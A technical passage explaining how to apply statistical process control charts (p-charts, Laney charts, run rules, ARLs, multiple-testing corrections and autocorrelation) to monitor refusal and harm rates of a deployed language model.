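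Zwetsloot and colleagues, including the Virginia Tech statistician William Woodall, are more cautious. They write that the individuals chart works well for proportions if the variation between samples comes only from chance causes and sampling error. Otherwise the chart counts variation from a removable cause as normal.

A deployed model can easily violate Woodall's condition. Suppose that during the baseline period the provider tries a stricter filter on one day in four, chosen at random, and the refusal rate on those days rises from 1.0% to 1.3%. With 100,000 conversations a day and no other variation between days, the individuals chart would have limits of roughly 0.7% and 1.4%. Every filtered day would fall within those limits, both during the baseline period and afterwards. On a p-chart, all of them would be well above the upper limit.

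The operator should therefore draw both sets of limits on the baseline data, and look for explanations of the days that fall between them before accepting the wider ones. Engineers at a circuit-board factory did something similar in a case that Chen and colleagues describe. The factory inspected 200,000 to 400,000 strips a day and found just under 1% defective, and 23 of 25 days fell outside the p-chart's limits. The engineers searched for causes, found none, and only then adopted Laney's chart, which had every day inside. (Three pairs of days in the published table have identical figures, so the data may not be entirely raw.)

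Laney's limits can be wrong when sample sizes vary a lot. Goedhart and Woodall (2021), in *Monitoring proportions with two components of common cause variation*, propose different limits for this case. According to Chen and colleagues, Goedhart and Woodall found Laney's limits too wide for small samples and too narrow for large ones. This happens because Laney multiplies the binomial sigma by a constant, while the variation between days doesn't depend on n. If an operator estimates σz as 3.3 on days with 100,000 conversations, a quiet day with 10,000 gets limits of ±0.99 points when ±0.42 would be right. A busy day with 400,000 gets limits of ±0.16 points, which are narrow enough to give a false-alarm probability of about 12%.

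Operators of language models can avoid this difficulty by labelling the same number of conversations every day. The number does not have to be large. In the example, labelling 20,000 conversations instead of 100,000 raises the total sigma only from 0.105 to 0.122 points, because most of the variation comes from users.

Wider limits also make real changes harder to detect. With limits of 1% ± 0.31 percentage points, a rise in the refusal rate from 1.0% to 1.1% is a shift of about one sigma, and Rule 1 takes seven weeks on average to detect it. The p-chart would give an alarm within a day or two, but it would also do so if the rate had not risen.

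### Fixed prompts and limits that are too wide

With a fixed prompt set, the binomial formula instead overstates the variation between runs. Suppose that of 1,000 prompts, the model never refuses 900, always refuses 80 and refuses the other 20 half the time. The average refusal rate is 9.0%, which gives the p-chart a sigma of 0.90 percentage points, but only those 20 prompts can change the result from one run to the next.

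If the answers are independent, a prompt that the model refuses with probability p adds p(1 − p) to the variance of the number of refusals. The 980 settled prompts add nothing and the 20 undecided ones add 0.25 each, for a total of 5. The standard deviation is therefore √5, or 2.24 refusals. This is 0.22 percentage points, so the p-chart's sigma is four times too large.

One p-chart sigma is nine refusals, and the daily count stays within nine of its average on all but about two days in a million. Rule 7, which gives an alarm when fifteen points in a row are within one sigma of the centre line, will therefore give one on day 15 and almost every day after that, although the model is healthy.

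Rule 1 is now nearly useless because it needs at least 118 refusals to signal, and this model cannot produce more than 100. Suppose an update makes the model refuse ten harmless prompts that it always used to answer. The count can then reach at most 110, so Rule 1 will never detect the change. With the correct sigma, the upper limit would be 96.7 refusals, and Rule 1 would have a 94% chance of detecting the change on the first day.

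Rules 5, 6 and 8 also depend on sigma and fail in the same way. Rules 2, 3 and 4 don't use it, but Rule 2 is sensitive to the position of the centre line when the count takes so few values. If the centre line is exactly 90 refusals, 18% of days fall on it and break any streak, and the chance that nine given days all fall on one side is 0.07%. If the baseline average is 90.3, a count of 90 falls below the line and the chance rises to 0.9%. Plotting the average of several runs a day reduces this effect because the possible values are closer together.

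The binomial formula would be correct if the operator drew 1,000 fresh prompts at random from a large pool every day, but the chart would be much noisier. The operator would need more than 16,000 fresh prompts a day to reach a sigma of 0.22 points. A fixed set is therefore much more sensitive to changes in the model, as long as the limits use its real sigma.

That sigma depends on how many prompts are undecided, which the operator has to measure. Nicholson (2026), in *Quantifying non-deterministic drift in large language models*, sent identical prompts 20 or 30 times each to two small models, OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini through its public interface and Meta's llama3.1-8b on a local machine. At temperature zero, the setting meant to remove randomness, the number of distinct answers was 24% of the number of runs for gpt-4o-mini and 9% for llama3.1-8b. At temperature 0.7 it was 99% for both. Slightly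 rewording the prompts at temperature zero raised the figures to 57% and 27%, which is another reason not to change the wording of a fixed prompt set.

Nicholson ran gpt-4o-mini in May and June 2025 and compared only the wording of answers, leaving out refusals. Repeated runs differed even at temperature zero, but the study did not measure how often a prompt changes from an answer to a refusal. Two differently worded answers can both be helpful, so the refusal rate may vary much less than the wording does.

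An operator can measure the variation directly by running the whole set ten times in one session. For each prompt, multiply the share of runs refused by the share not refused, then by 10/9 to correct for the small number of runs. The sum over all prompts estimates the variance of the number of refusals in a single run. This estimate covers only variation within one session, so if the daily results vary clearly more than it predicts, something is changing between days, such as the provider's serving software, and the operator should investigate before setting limits.

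Laney's chart and the individuals chart both work for fixed prompts because their limits narrow when the data vary less than the binomial formula predicts. In this example, σz would be about 0.25.

### Rare harms and the gaps between them

Suppose an operator labels 5,000 conversations a day and one conversation in 10,000 is harmful. The expected number is 0.5 a day, and 61% of days have none, so they fall below the centre line. The probability that nine days in a row fall below the line is therefore 1.1%, compared with 0.2% when each day is equally likely to fall above or below it. Such a run appears after 226 days on average, instead of 1,022.

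Rule 1 also gives too many false alarms. The upper limit is 2.6 cases, so three or more harmful conversations in a day raise an alarm. That happens about once every 70 days even when the model has not changed. There is no lower limit, so Rule 1 cannot detect a judge that has stopped flagging harmful answers.

Wheeler (2021), replying to a reader of *So You Want to Use a p-Chart?*, says whole-number counts don't interfere with the individuals chart until the average falls below one per period. Many hospital charts have averages below that. Neuburger and colleagues (2017) use the example of a hospital that operates on about 30 bowel-cancer patients a month, 3% of whom die within 90 days. That is 0.9 expected deaths a month, and about 40% of months would have none.

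One solution is to plot the gap between harmful answers. Each time the judge finds one, the operator plots the number of conversations labelled since the last. Counting conversations instead of days keeps changes in sample size from affecting the chart. In this example the average gap is 10,000 conversations, or two days.

Gaps are strongly skewed, so three-sigma limits don't suit them. The standard deviation of the gap is about equal to its mean, which puts the upper three-sigma limit at four times the mean and the lower one below zero. For a normal distribution, three-sigma limits leave 0.135% of values beyond each limit. The limits that do the same for these gaps are 13 and about 66,000 conversations. A gap longer than 66,000 conversations, or thirteen days, would be a good reason to check the judge.

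Rule 2 also needs adjusting, because 63% of gaps are shorter than the mean. With the centre line at the mean, the probability that nine gaps in a row fall below it is 1.6%, which is worse than on the daily chart. Placing the centre line at the median, about 6,900 conversations, restores the usual 0.2% on each side.

Transforming skewed data to look normal, as some textbooks suggest, can make an increase in harm harder to detect on a gap chart. Zwetsloot and colleagues cite a study of exponentially distributed data in which a widely recommended power transformation made it exceptionally hard to detect a fall in the mean. Gaps like these are nearly exponential, and their mean falls when harm becomes more frequent.

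A single gap between harmful answers is a poor guide to deterioration, even with the right limits, because two harmful answers can easily occur close together by chance. A better method is to count the conversations until the fourth harmful answer, plot that number and start again. The table compares three rules, each set to give about one false alarm in 570 days.

| Alarm when | Average delay if harm doubles | Average delay if harm rises fivefold |
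|---|---|---|
| A day has four or more harmful answers | 53 days | 4.1 days |
| One gap is 35 conversations or fewer | 143 days | 23 days |
| Four harmful answers come within 9,110 conversations | 36 days | 2.4 days |

No rule detects a doubling quickly, because one harmful answer a day provides little evidence. An operator who needs to know sooner has to label more conversations or search for harm with difficult test prompts.

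### Limits estimated from a short baseline

Because the limits are estimates, two operators with identical models will get different limits by chance, and their charts will give false alarms at different rates. Chen and colleagues simulated 10,000 baseline periods and calculated the in-control ARL of the chart from each. The table shows the results for a constant 5% rate and 300 answers per point, for which a p-chart using the true rate has an ARL of 366. Figures in brackets are standard deviations of the ARL across charts.

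| Baseline points | Average ARL, p-chart | Average ARL, Laney's chart |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 344 (183) | 437 (457) |
| 50 | 336 (128) | 453 (410) |
| 100 | 335 (100) | 427 (334) |
| 1,000 | 363 (25) | 331 (98) |
| 5,000 | 366 (4) | 358 (35) |

A few charts with very wide limits raise the average for Laney's chart with 20 points, so the high average is less reassuring than it looks. Laney's chart varies more than the p-chart because it requires estimating σz as well as the average rate. Wheeler granted that the binomial formula has the advantage of less variation, but this matters little if the formula is wrong.

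Textbooks usually recommend 20 or 25 baseline points. For an individuals chart with 25 independent, normally distributed points, the estimate of sigma has a standard error of about 19%. Even if the centre line is exactly right, one chart in ten will have an in-control average run length (ARL) below about 45 points, and one in ten will have an ARL above about 5,000. On a daily chart, those ARLs correspond to an average of one false alarm every six weeks and one every fourteen years, and an operator can't tell from the chart which is closer to their own rate.

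Underestimating sigma causes the most obvious problem, which is more frequent false alarms. Trip and Wieringa (2003), in *Individuals Charts and Additional Tests for Changes in Spread*, calculated the ARL of an individuals chart when the true sigma is larger than the one used for the limits. The ARL falls from 370 to 61 if the true sigma is 1.25 times as large, and to 22 if it is 1.5 times as large. With 25 baseline points, the true sigma will be at least 1.25 times the estimate in about one chart in seven.

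Researchers who have studied the problem recommend far longer baselines. Under one criterion, which Chen and colleagues take from earlier work, the standard deviation of the ARL between charts should be at most 10% of the intended ARL. In the case in the table, the p-chart needed 1,000 points to meet it and Laney's chart needed 5,000. In another case, with 3,000 answers per point and a rate of 0.5%, Laney's chart needed about 3,000. At one point a day, 1,000 points take almost three years and 5,000 almost fourteen, which is longer than any model stays in service unchanged.

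Part of the error comes from using differences between neighbouring points. The ordinary standard deviation of 25 independent points has a standard error of 14%, compared with 19% for the moving-range method. In *Bridging the Gap Between Theory and Practice in Basic Statistical Process Monitoring*, Woodall (2017) argued that baseline data need more emphasis and that using sample ranges to estimate sigma should be reconsidered. But the ordinary standard deviation also includes any shift during the baseline period, as Shewhart's insulation measurements showed, so it is safer only when the baseline is stable.

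Wider limits can protect against the worst false-alarm rates. With 25 baseline points, setting limits at 3.9 estimated sigmas instead of 3 gives a 90% chance that the in-control ARL is at least 370. But wider limits also make detection much slower. When the estimate of sigma is correct, a two-sigma shift takes an average of 37 points to detect instead of six.

A fixed prompt set is a better solution because the operator can run it more than once a day. Ten runs a day for 25 days give 250 results, enough to estimate sigma to within about 5% from the spread within days. For charts of single runs, the middle 80% would then average about 210–680 points between false alarms, instead of 45–5,000. This works only if results vary no more between days than within them, which the operator can check with the same data. The operator can't do this with live traffic, because each day's mix of users occurs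 only once.

Zwetsloot and colleagues advise removing unusual values from the baseline only when they have an assignable cause, because removing valid data biases the estimates. If an operator deletes the few days with the highest and lowest rates just because they look odd, the estimated sigma will be too small and the chart will give false alarms on similar days later.

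## Counting false alarms when several rules and several charts run together

Setting the limits correctly controls the false-alarm rate of Rule 1 only. Each extra rule or chart adds more false alarms. These are easiest to count when the points are independent and normally distributed, with a known centre line and sigma. Few safety metrics meet those conditions, so the actual number of false alarms will usually be higher than this count.

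### How often each rule gives a false alarm

Rule 1 gives a false alarm on 0.27% of points, so the average run length (ARL) is 370 points, but individual waits vary widely. On a daily chart, one operator in ten gets the first false alarm by day 39, and half get it by day 257.

For Rule 2, the probability that nine given points all fall on one side of the center line is 1/256, but the ARL is 511. After the first point, each new point has an even chance of falling on the same side as the one before, and the rule signals after eight such matches in a row. That takes an average of 2 + 4 + 8 + … + 256 = 510 more points, or 511 including the first.

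Alarms cluster because, after a run of nine, the tenth point falls on the same side of the center line half the time and completes the pattern again. This makes the ARL about 512 points, twice the reciprocal of the 1/256 alarm rate. If the software marked every point that completes a run of nine, the operator would see about 20 marks over 5,120 points, but they would belong to only about 10 separate runs.

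For Rule 3, six different values can come in 6! = 720 orders, all equally likely when the process is in control. Two of these orders, steadily rising and steadily falling, trigger the rule, so the chance that six given points trigger it is 2/720, or 1/360. A seventh point extends a rise only if it is the highest of the seven, which has a probability of 1/7. The clusters are therefore small, and the ARL of 422 is much closer to the reciprocal, 360.

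The table gives these figures for all eight rules. A rule's window probability is the chance that its pattern appears in a given stretch of points of the required length.

| Rule | Points in the window | Window probability | Its reciprocal | ARL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.27% | 370 | 370 |
| 2 | 9 | 0.39% | 256 | 511 |
| 3 | 6 | 0.28% | 360 | 422 |
| 4 | 14 | 0.46% | 219 | 601 |
| 5 | 3 | 0.31% | 327 | 511 |
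| 6 | 5 | 0.55% | 181 | about 290 |
| 7 | 15 | 0.33% | 307 | 963 |
| 8 | 8 | 0.01% | 9,730 | about 14,250 |

Of the first four rules, Rule 4 produces the largest clusters of false alarms. After fourteen points have alternated up and down, the fifteenth continues the pattern 64% of the time, which triggers the rule again. About 399 million of the 87 billion possible orderings of fourteen points alternate throughout.

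Rule 6 meets Nelson's bound of five false signals in a thousand for each test if the software gives an alarm only when the latest point is itself more than one sigma from the center line, as Western Electric's marking system requires. The false alarm rate is then 4.5 in a thousand. Without that condition, the rule seems to exceed the bound.

The number of alarms per point therefore depends on the software as well as the rule. If the software marks every completed pattern, Rule 2 marks 0.39% of points. If it restarts its count after each alarm, the rate is 1/511, or 0.20%. More generally, *Alarm rates for quality control charts* (1995) reports that a single alarm probability and the ARL are directly related only for basic charts like Shewhart's. *A Simple Relation between the Pattern Probability and the Rate of False Signals* (Hwang and Trietsch, 1996) derives a formula linking the two quantities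 in its title for six of the eight patterns in Western Electric's handbook.

CRAN's *ARL by Monte Carlo simulation*, the guide to a control-chart package for the R programming language, gives an ARL of about 256 for nine points in a row and 64 for seven, but these are the reciprocals of the window probabilities. The correct ARLs are 511 and 127, so an operator who trusted the guide would expect about twice as many false alarms as either rule produces.

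Overlapping windows can also make a rule look more sensitive than it is. *On the Performance of Different Control Charting Rules* (Riaz, Mehmood and Does, 2011) applied two rules to Shewhart's 204 insulation measurements, averaged in fours to give 51 points. The first rule signals when a point falls outside the limits. The second uses slightly wider limits and signals when at least one of the last two points falls outside them. With both false-alarm rates set at 0.27%, the first rule gave 10 signals and the second gave 13. But the second rule counts an extreme point twice, once when it is the latest point and again when it is the previous one. Its 13 signals come from at most eight extreme points, fewer than the ten the first rule found.

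An ARL normally assumes a chart with no history. *Steady-State Run Length Analysis of a Shewhart Quality Control Chart* (1992) deals with charts that have been running for some time. Under Rule 2, the expected wait for a false alarm after r points in a row on one side is 512 − 2ʳ points. If the last seven points are all above the line, the expected wait is still 384 points, but there is a one-in-four chance of a false alarm within two days.

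### Calculating an ARL with a Markov chain

The figures for single rules aren't enough to work out how often several rules together give false alarms, because one unusual point can count towards more than one rule. Champ and Woodall (1987), in *Exact Results for Shewhart Control Charts with Supplementary Runs Rules*, solved this problem with a Markov chain, a model in which the probability of the next state depends only on the current one.

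Klein (2000), in *Two Alternatives to the Shewhart X Control Chart*, used the method on a rule simple enough to solve by hand. The chart gives an alarm when two successive points both fall above an upper limit, or both fall below a lower one. Let p be the chance that a point falls above the upper limit, and also the chance that it falls below the lower limit. Before an alarm, the chart can be in one of three states:

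- State 1: the latest point is between the limits, or there are no points yet.
- State 2: the latest point is above the upper limit.
- State 3: the latest point is below the lower limit.

Let M₁, M₂ and M₃ be the expected number of further points until the alarm, starting from each state. The chart is symmetrical, so M₃ equals M₂.

From state 1, the operator plots one point. It falls between the limits with probability 1 − 2p, leaving the chart in state 1, and otherwise moves the chart to state 2 or 3:

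M₁ = 1 + (1 − 2p)M₁ + 2pM₂

From state 2, a second point above the upper limit raises the alarm, so it adds no further wait. A point between the limits returns the chart to state 1, and a point below the lower limit moves it to state 3:

M₂ = 1 + (1 − 2p)M₁ + pM₂

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives M₁ = (1 + p)M₂. Putting that into the first equation gives M₂ = 1/(2p²), and therefore:

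ARL = M₁ = (1 + p)/(2p²)

Klein wanted the same ARL as Rule 1, 370.4, which requires p = 0.037422 and limits 1.7814 sigma from the centre line. With those limits, Klein's rule is faster than Rule 1 at detecting shifts of up to about 2.6 sigma. The chance that two given points raise an alarm is 2p², or 0.28%. The ARL is 13 points longer than the reciprocal of that chance, 357, again because the windows overlap.

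Klein mentions a case that Hurwitz and Mathur described in 1992. An industrial site had found three extra run rules difficult to operate and replaced them with a single two-in-a-row rule at 1.5 sigma. Hurwitz and Mathur intended the new rule to roughly match the old rules' ARL of 92. At 1.5 sigma, p is 0.0668 and the formula gives an ARL of about 120, so the new rule gave somewhat fewer false alarms than the old ones. Klein found it interesting that nobody had reported trouble with either rate.

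Standard rules need a longer memory. For two points out of three, the chain must record where the last two points fell, which takes seven states before the alarm. The number grows quickly when rules run together, so Champ and Woodall also published a computer program to build the states. In the version in SAS's *ARL With Supplementary Run Rules*, the user describes each rule with four numbers, k, m, a and b, meaning that k of the last m points fall between a and b sigmas from the centre line. The upper half of Rule 5 is 2, 3, 2, 3, because Rule 1 already covers anything beyond three sigma. The program then works as follows:

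1. For each rule, record which recent points fell in its zone, and drop any that can no longer help to complete the pattern.
2. For each state, find the next state for every zone where a new point could fall.
3. Take the probability of each zone from the normal distribution, shifted if the user wants to know how quickly the rules detect a change.
4. Calculate the probability that the first alarm comes at point 1, 2, 3 and so on, until these add up to 99.999%, and average the results.

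Rules 3 and 4 don't fit this scheme because they compare points with each other instead of with fixed zones. A chain for them would also have to include the latest value in its state, so simulation is usually easier.

### What combining the rules costs

Adding window probabilities overstates the false-alarm rate. For Rules 1 and 5, the sum is 0.270% + 0.306% = 0.576%, which suggests one alarm every 174 points. *Simulation Study of Average Run Lengths in Statistical Process Control* (Durtka, 2018) gives Champ and Woodall's exact average run length for this pair as 225.4 points.

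Part of the error comes from overlapping windows. The operator can avoid this part by adding the reciprocals of the ARLs instead, which gives 1/370 + 1/511, or one alarm in 215 points. The rest arises because both rules can react to the same points. A point beyond three sigma triggers Rule 1 and can also complete the pattern for Rule 5, but it counts as only one alarm.

The full Western Electric set gives a false alarm every 91.75 points on average. NIST's *Choosing a Sampling Plan*, part of an engineering handbook from the US standards institute that also covers control charts, quotes this exact figure from Champ and Woodall. Adding window probabilities gives an estimate of one alarm every 52 points, and adding the reciprocals of the ARLs gives an estimate of one every 83.

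That figure assumes a run of eight points on one side, as NIST's diagram of the rules shows, rather than Nelson's nine. Analyse-it gives 91.75 for Rules 1, 2, 5 and 6 but lists Rule 2 as "8/9 points", so its users could easily apply the number to the wrong rule. A Markov chain like Klein's, with one state for each length of run, gives an ARL of 153 for Rule 1 combined with a run of eight, and 217 with a run of nine. Using Nelson's nine in the full set would raise the ARL from 92 to roughly 110.

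Nelson's bound for Rules 1 to 4 together, one false signal in a hundred, holds up in simulation. Bower (2020), in *Run Rules with Autocorrelated Data for Continued Process Verification*, tested the set for drug manufacturers by simulating a billion values at a time. With independent points, 0.87% of them raised at least one alarm, or one in 115. (With a lag-1 autocorrelation of 0.5 it was 2.30%.)

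Bower's result agrees closely with the single-rule ARLs, whose reciprocals (0.270%, 0.196%, 0.237% and 0.166%) add up to 0.869%. Adding them works here because these four rules seldom give an alarm at the same point, and because Bower required a complete new pattern before a rule could give another alarm. In Bower's worked example, Rule 3 gives an alarm for an upward trend at the tenth batch and, although the trend continues, doesn't give another until the sixteenth. Software that marks every completed pattern would mark about 1.4% of points and exceed Nelson's bound.

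Rule 1 accounts for 31% of the false alarms from Nelson's routine set, and the three added rules account for the rest. For sets whose rules overlap more, *Signal Probabilities of Runs Rules Supplementing a Shewhart Control Chart* (Champ and Woodall, 1997) gives a method for calculating the probability that any subset of the rules causes the alarm. An operator could use it to identify a rule that causes many false alarms but is seldom the first to detect a real change.

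Exact figures for all eight rules are harder to find. Walker, Philpot and Clement simulated eight run tests in *False Signal Rates for the Shewhart Control Chart with Supplementary Runs Tests* (1991) and concluded that the false signal rate can be "fairly high", particularly with more tests and more points. Does and Schriever studied the distribution of run lengths for single and combined tests in *Variables control chart limits and tests for special causes* (1992). According to Riaz and colleagues, that study showed that using all the rules makes the in-control run length too short for practical purposes.

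Adding the reciprocals of the single-rule ARLs for all eight rules gives an estimated alarm rate of 1.5%, or one alarm in 66 points. Some of those alarms would coincide, so the true rate is probably around one in 70.

| Rules in use | Average points per false alarm | False alarms a year on a daily chart |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 370 | 1.0 |
| 1 and 5 | 225 | 1.6 |
| 1 and 2 | 217 | 1.7 |
| 1 to 4 | 115 | 3.2 |
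| 1, 5, 6 and a run of eight | 92 | 4.0 |
| All eight | about 70 | about 5 |

For one daily chart, the false alarms in the last row are tolerable if each takes an hour to investigate. AgentSPC's and Kernel Crush's advice to apply eight rules is therefore workable if the points are independent and normal and the operator has only a few charts.

These results also depend on the data being normally distributed. Durtka simulated Rules 1 and 5 together on data from other distributions, plotting the mean of a small sample at each point. The exact in-control ARL for normal data is 225. In the simulations it was 386 for a uniform distribution, which has no tails, 123 for a double exponential distribution, which has long tails, and 183 for a skewed lognormal distribution. Each simulated figure comes from 1,000 charts, so an error of several per cent is likely, but the differences are much larger.

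### Twenty charts at once

A model's operator will usually want more than one chart. Charting five categories of harm in four languages, for example, takes twenty. If each chart gets one point a day and uses Rules 1 to 4, the expected number of false alarms across all twenty in a 30-day month is 20 × 30 × 0.0087, or about five. With Rule 1 alone it is 1.6, and with all eight rules it is between eight and nine.

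A single chart with Rules 1 to 4 has a chance of 1 − 0.9913³⁰, or about 23%, of giving at least one false alarm in 30 points. The chance is nearer 20% for a chart that starts empty, because Rules 2 to 4 can't give an alarm in the first few days. The same formula gives 58% over 100 points and 96% over a year. With twenty independent charts, the chance of a month without any false alarm is about 0.5%.

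*Two Types of Errors When Using SPC*, a chapter from a book on control charts, recommends 20 to 30 points per chart for the three-sigma rule with two run rules, to balance false signals against missed ones. That suits a one-time review of a finished period. But an operator who monitors a model continuously would have to start a new chart every month, and twelve short charts would together give nearly as many false alarms as one long one.

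Measuring more often adds false alarms, just as adding charts does. In an example from Thomas Bzik, writing for the standards body ASTM International, a single chart with a point every four minutes produces nearly one Rule 1 false alarm a day.

The false-alarm rate for a group of charts is the sum of the individual rates, and can't be found by simply averaging the ARLs. Suppose two operators set their chart limits from short baselines, and one chart ends up with an ARL of 45 points and the other with 5,000. The average ARL of 2,522 suggests that false alarms are rare, but with one point a day on each chart, the two together give about eight a year, nearly all from the first. Bischak and Trietsch (2007), in *The rate of false signals in X-bar control charts with estimated limits*, argue that the ARL is a confusing measure when limits are estimated, and prefer the rate of false signals.

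### Metrics that move together

Charts for the same model are rarely independent. The refusal rate and the harmful-output rate may come from the same answers, labelled by the same judge. Correlation between charts changes when false alarms occur, but not the expected number of them.

In the extreme case, all twenty charts would show the same thing. They would still give five false alarms a month on average, but all twenty would alarm together about once every 115 days. With independent charts, the operator would have at least one false alarm on 16% of days, or about five days a month. The correlated charts would be less work for the operator because twenty alarms on one day need only one investigation.

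Bzik similarly says that alarms from correlated measurements are likely to share a root cause or come from the same measurement artefact. For a language model, that artefact could be a change in the judge, which would affect every chart that uses its labels.

Simultaneous alarms can also be evidence of a shared cause. On twenty independent charts with Rules 1 to 4, three or more false alarms would occur on the same day about once in four years. When this happens, the operator should first look for something the charts have in common, such as a new safeguard or a new version of the judge. This evidence is weaker if the charts are correlated even when the model is in control, because a single unlucky sample can push several of them over their limits.

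But alarms regularly coincide only when the correlation is very high. If two metrics have a correlation of 0.8 and one crosses its upper three-sigma limit by chance, the other crosses its own upper limit on the same day only about 28% of the time. An operator shouldn't dismiss an alarm just because a closely related chart looks normal.

### Subgroups and corrections for multiple testing

Splitting a metric into subgroups produces more false alarms, but it can reveal changes that are hard to see in the overall rate. Suppose an operator sends 1,000 fresh prompts a day, 50 in each of twenty languages, and the model normally refuses 10% of them. If the binomial formula holds, sigma is 0.95 percentage points for the overall rate and 4.2 points for a single language.

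If the refusal rate in one language rises to 30%, the overall rate rises by only one point, about one sigma, and Rule 1 takes nearly six weeks on average to detect it. On that language's own chart, the rise is 4.7 sigma, and the chance of an alarm on the first day is 86%.

The overall chart is better at detecting a small change in every language. A rise from 10% to 12% everywhere is a shift of about two sigma on the overall chart but less than half a sigma on each language's chart. An operator who wants to detect both kinds of change needs both kinds of chart, so they have to control false alarms without dropping the subgroup charts.

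The Bonferroni correction, the usual correction for multiple testing, divides the acceptable false-alarm probability by the number of tests. To keep the chance of any false Rule 1 alarm across twenty charts at 0.27% a day, the chance for each chart must be only 0.0135%, which requires limits at 3.82 sigma instead of 3. The correction works whether or not the charts are correlated, but the limits are wider than necessary when the charts are strongly correlated.

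Wider limits make detection much slower:

| Shift in the mean | Average delay with 3-sigma limits | Average delay with 3.82-sigma limits |
|---|---|---|
| 1 sigma | 44 days | about 410 days |
| 2 sigma | 6 days | 29 days |
| 3 sigma | 2 days | 5 days |

Run rules are harder to correct because a run's length must be a whole number. To divide Rule 2's false-alarm rate by twenty, the operator needs an ARL of 20 × 511, or 10,220 points. Thirteen points in a row give an ARL of 8,191 and fourteen give 16,383, so the operator must choose between thirteen, which gives slightly too many false alarms, and fourteen, which takes at least two weeks to signal.

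A less strict approach controls the false discovery rate, the expected share of false alarms among all alarms. It is useful when several charts often have real changes at the same time. But a deployed model should be in control on most days, and on those days every alarm is false. Setting the false discovery rate at 5% for each day's twenty independent Rule 1 tests would still give at least one false alarm on 5% of those days, or about 18 days a year.

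These calculations don't cover an operator who looks at the data first and then switches on whichever rule seems to fit. Analyse-it advises choosing the tests beforehand from knowledge of the process. The same problem arises with subgroups. An operator who searches through a hundred possible ways to split the prompts and charts the one that looks strangest has in effect run a hundred charts.

NIST notes that some users add the Western Electric rules but take their alarms "less seriously" when troubleshooting. This saves work, but staff may learn to ignore the chart. Using fewer rules on the less important charts reduces false alarms more directly. With Rules 1 to 4 on two main charts and only Rule 1 on eighteen subgroup charts, the expected number of false alarms falls from five a month to two. Widening the subgroup limits to 3.5 sigma reduces it to about 0.8 a month if the points are normally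 distributed. In the single-language example, the wider limits would still give a 78% chance of detecting the rise to 30% on the first day.

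## Measuring autocorrelation and working out its effect on each rule

The false-alarm counts so far assume that the points are independent. Lag-1 autocorrelation, the correlation between each point and the next, measures how wrong that assumption is. If it is 0.3 and today's refusal rate is one sigma above the mean, the best guess for tomorrow is 0.3 sigma above the mean.

### Why neighbouring days resemble each other

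Weekly cycles are the easiest cause of autocorrelation to recognise, and they can appear even when the prompts are fixed. In *Daily and Weekly Periodicity in Large Language Model Performance*, Tschisgale and Wulff (2026) sent the same physics task to one fixed version of GPT-4o ten times every three hours from August to October 2025. The average score had no long-term drift, but daily and weekly rhythms accounted for about 20% of its variance and moved it by about 14% of the full scale from peak to trough. Tschisgale and Wulff suspect server load, since providers may save computing power at busy times by sending requests to compressed versions of a model. The study covered only one model and one task, and a refusal rate may behave differently. Running the prompts at the same hour every day removes the time-of-day effect but keeps any difference between weekdays and weekends.

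Lag-1 autocorrelation is a poor way to detect a weekly cycle. Suppose a rate has one level on weekdays and a lower one on weekends, and this cycle accounts for half of the variance. The lag-1 autocorrelation is then only 0.15, but the correlation between points seven days apart is 0.5, so the operator should check lag 7 as well. The cycle also makes Rule 2 less likely to give a false alarm, because the low weekend points interrupt runs above the centre line. The chance that nine given points all fall on the same side of the centre line drops from 0.39% to about 0.05%. These interruptions will also make Rule 2 slow to detect a real rise.

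Users' topics also change slowly, as when students revise for exams or a news story lasts for weeks. In the earlier example of a service with a 1% refusal rate, the true rate varied between days with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. If that true rate has a lag-1 autocorrelation of 0.6, the plotted rate has an autocorrelation of 0.05 with 1,000 conversations a day, 0.30 with 10,000 and 0.55 with 100,000, because sampling noise weakens the autocorrelation more when there are fewer conversations.

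Repeat users have a similar effect. With 10,000 conversations a day, sigma under the binomial formula is about ten refusals. A customer whose automated job triggers 30 refusals a day for ten days raises ten successive points by about three sigma. Here too, sampling one conversation per user limits the effect.

The judge can also change if its provider silently updates the model. Li (2026) studied such updates in *Who Drifted* and found that replacing one Gemini model with another raised scores by 0.03 to 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. According to *PromptOps* (2026), even an unchanged judge can start to agree less with human labels when the cases it scores change. A slow change in users' topics can therefore affect the chart through both the answers and the judge's mistakes.

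*The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (2026) describes a service whose staff relabel about 300 items a week and retune the LLM judge when its agreement with people falls. Each retuning can cause a step in the series, and a step during the baseline period looks like autocorrelation. If otherwise independent points rise by one sigma halfway through a long baseline, the lag-1 autocorrelation is about 0.2; if they rise by two sigma, it is about 0.5. The operator should therefore look for a step before deciding that the series is naturally autocorrelated.

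### Rolling averages

Dashboards often show a seven-day average, updated daily. This series is strongly autocorrelated even if the days are independent, because Monday's average and Tuesday's share six of their seven days. If each day has variance σ², the average has variance 7σ²/49, and two neighbouring averages have covariance 6σ²/49. The lag-1 autocorrelation is the covariance divided by the variance, which is 6/7 or about 0.86. The autocorrelation falls by 1/7 with each further day of lag and reaches zero at lag 7.

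Using a seven-day average greatly increases false alarms from run rules. When the average moves forward a day, it changes by one-seventh of the difference between the new day and the day that drops out. Five successive changes involve ten different days, so the changes are independent, and each is equally likely to be up or down. The chance that all five go the same way, which triggers Rule 3, is 2 × (1/2)⁵, or one in 16, compared with one in 360 for independent points. An operator would see a false trend roughly once a month.

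Rule 1 gives even more false alarms if the operator estimates sigma from the differences between neighbouring points, as is usual on an individuals chart. Autocorrelation makes these differences small, so the estimate is only 38% of the true sigma. About 26% of days then fall outside the limits when nothing is wrong.

Baudin (2019) points out in *More About the Math of the Process Behavior Chart* that any statistic with "moving" in its name is autocorrelated by construction. For example, a moving range is the absolute difference between one point and the next, so successive moving ranges share a point. This gives them a correlation of 0.22 even when the data are independent and normal. Run rules are therefore unreliable on a chart of moving ranges too.

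Testing a rolling window after every new observation also makes false alarms more likely, because each test is another chance for one. Li simulated what he calls industry practice for monitoring a judge, which is to compare its scores with human labels over a rolling window and apply a test at the 5% level each time. This method gave a false alarm on 75% of streams in which nothing changed. On streams with a change, 16 of its 60 detections came before the change.

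### Estimating autocorrelation from a baseline

The calculation takes three steps:

1. Subtract the average of the baseline points from each point.
2. Multiply each deviation by the next one, and add up the products.
3. Divide by the sum of the squared deviations.

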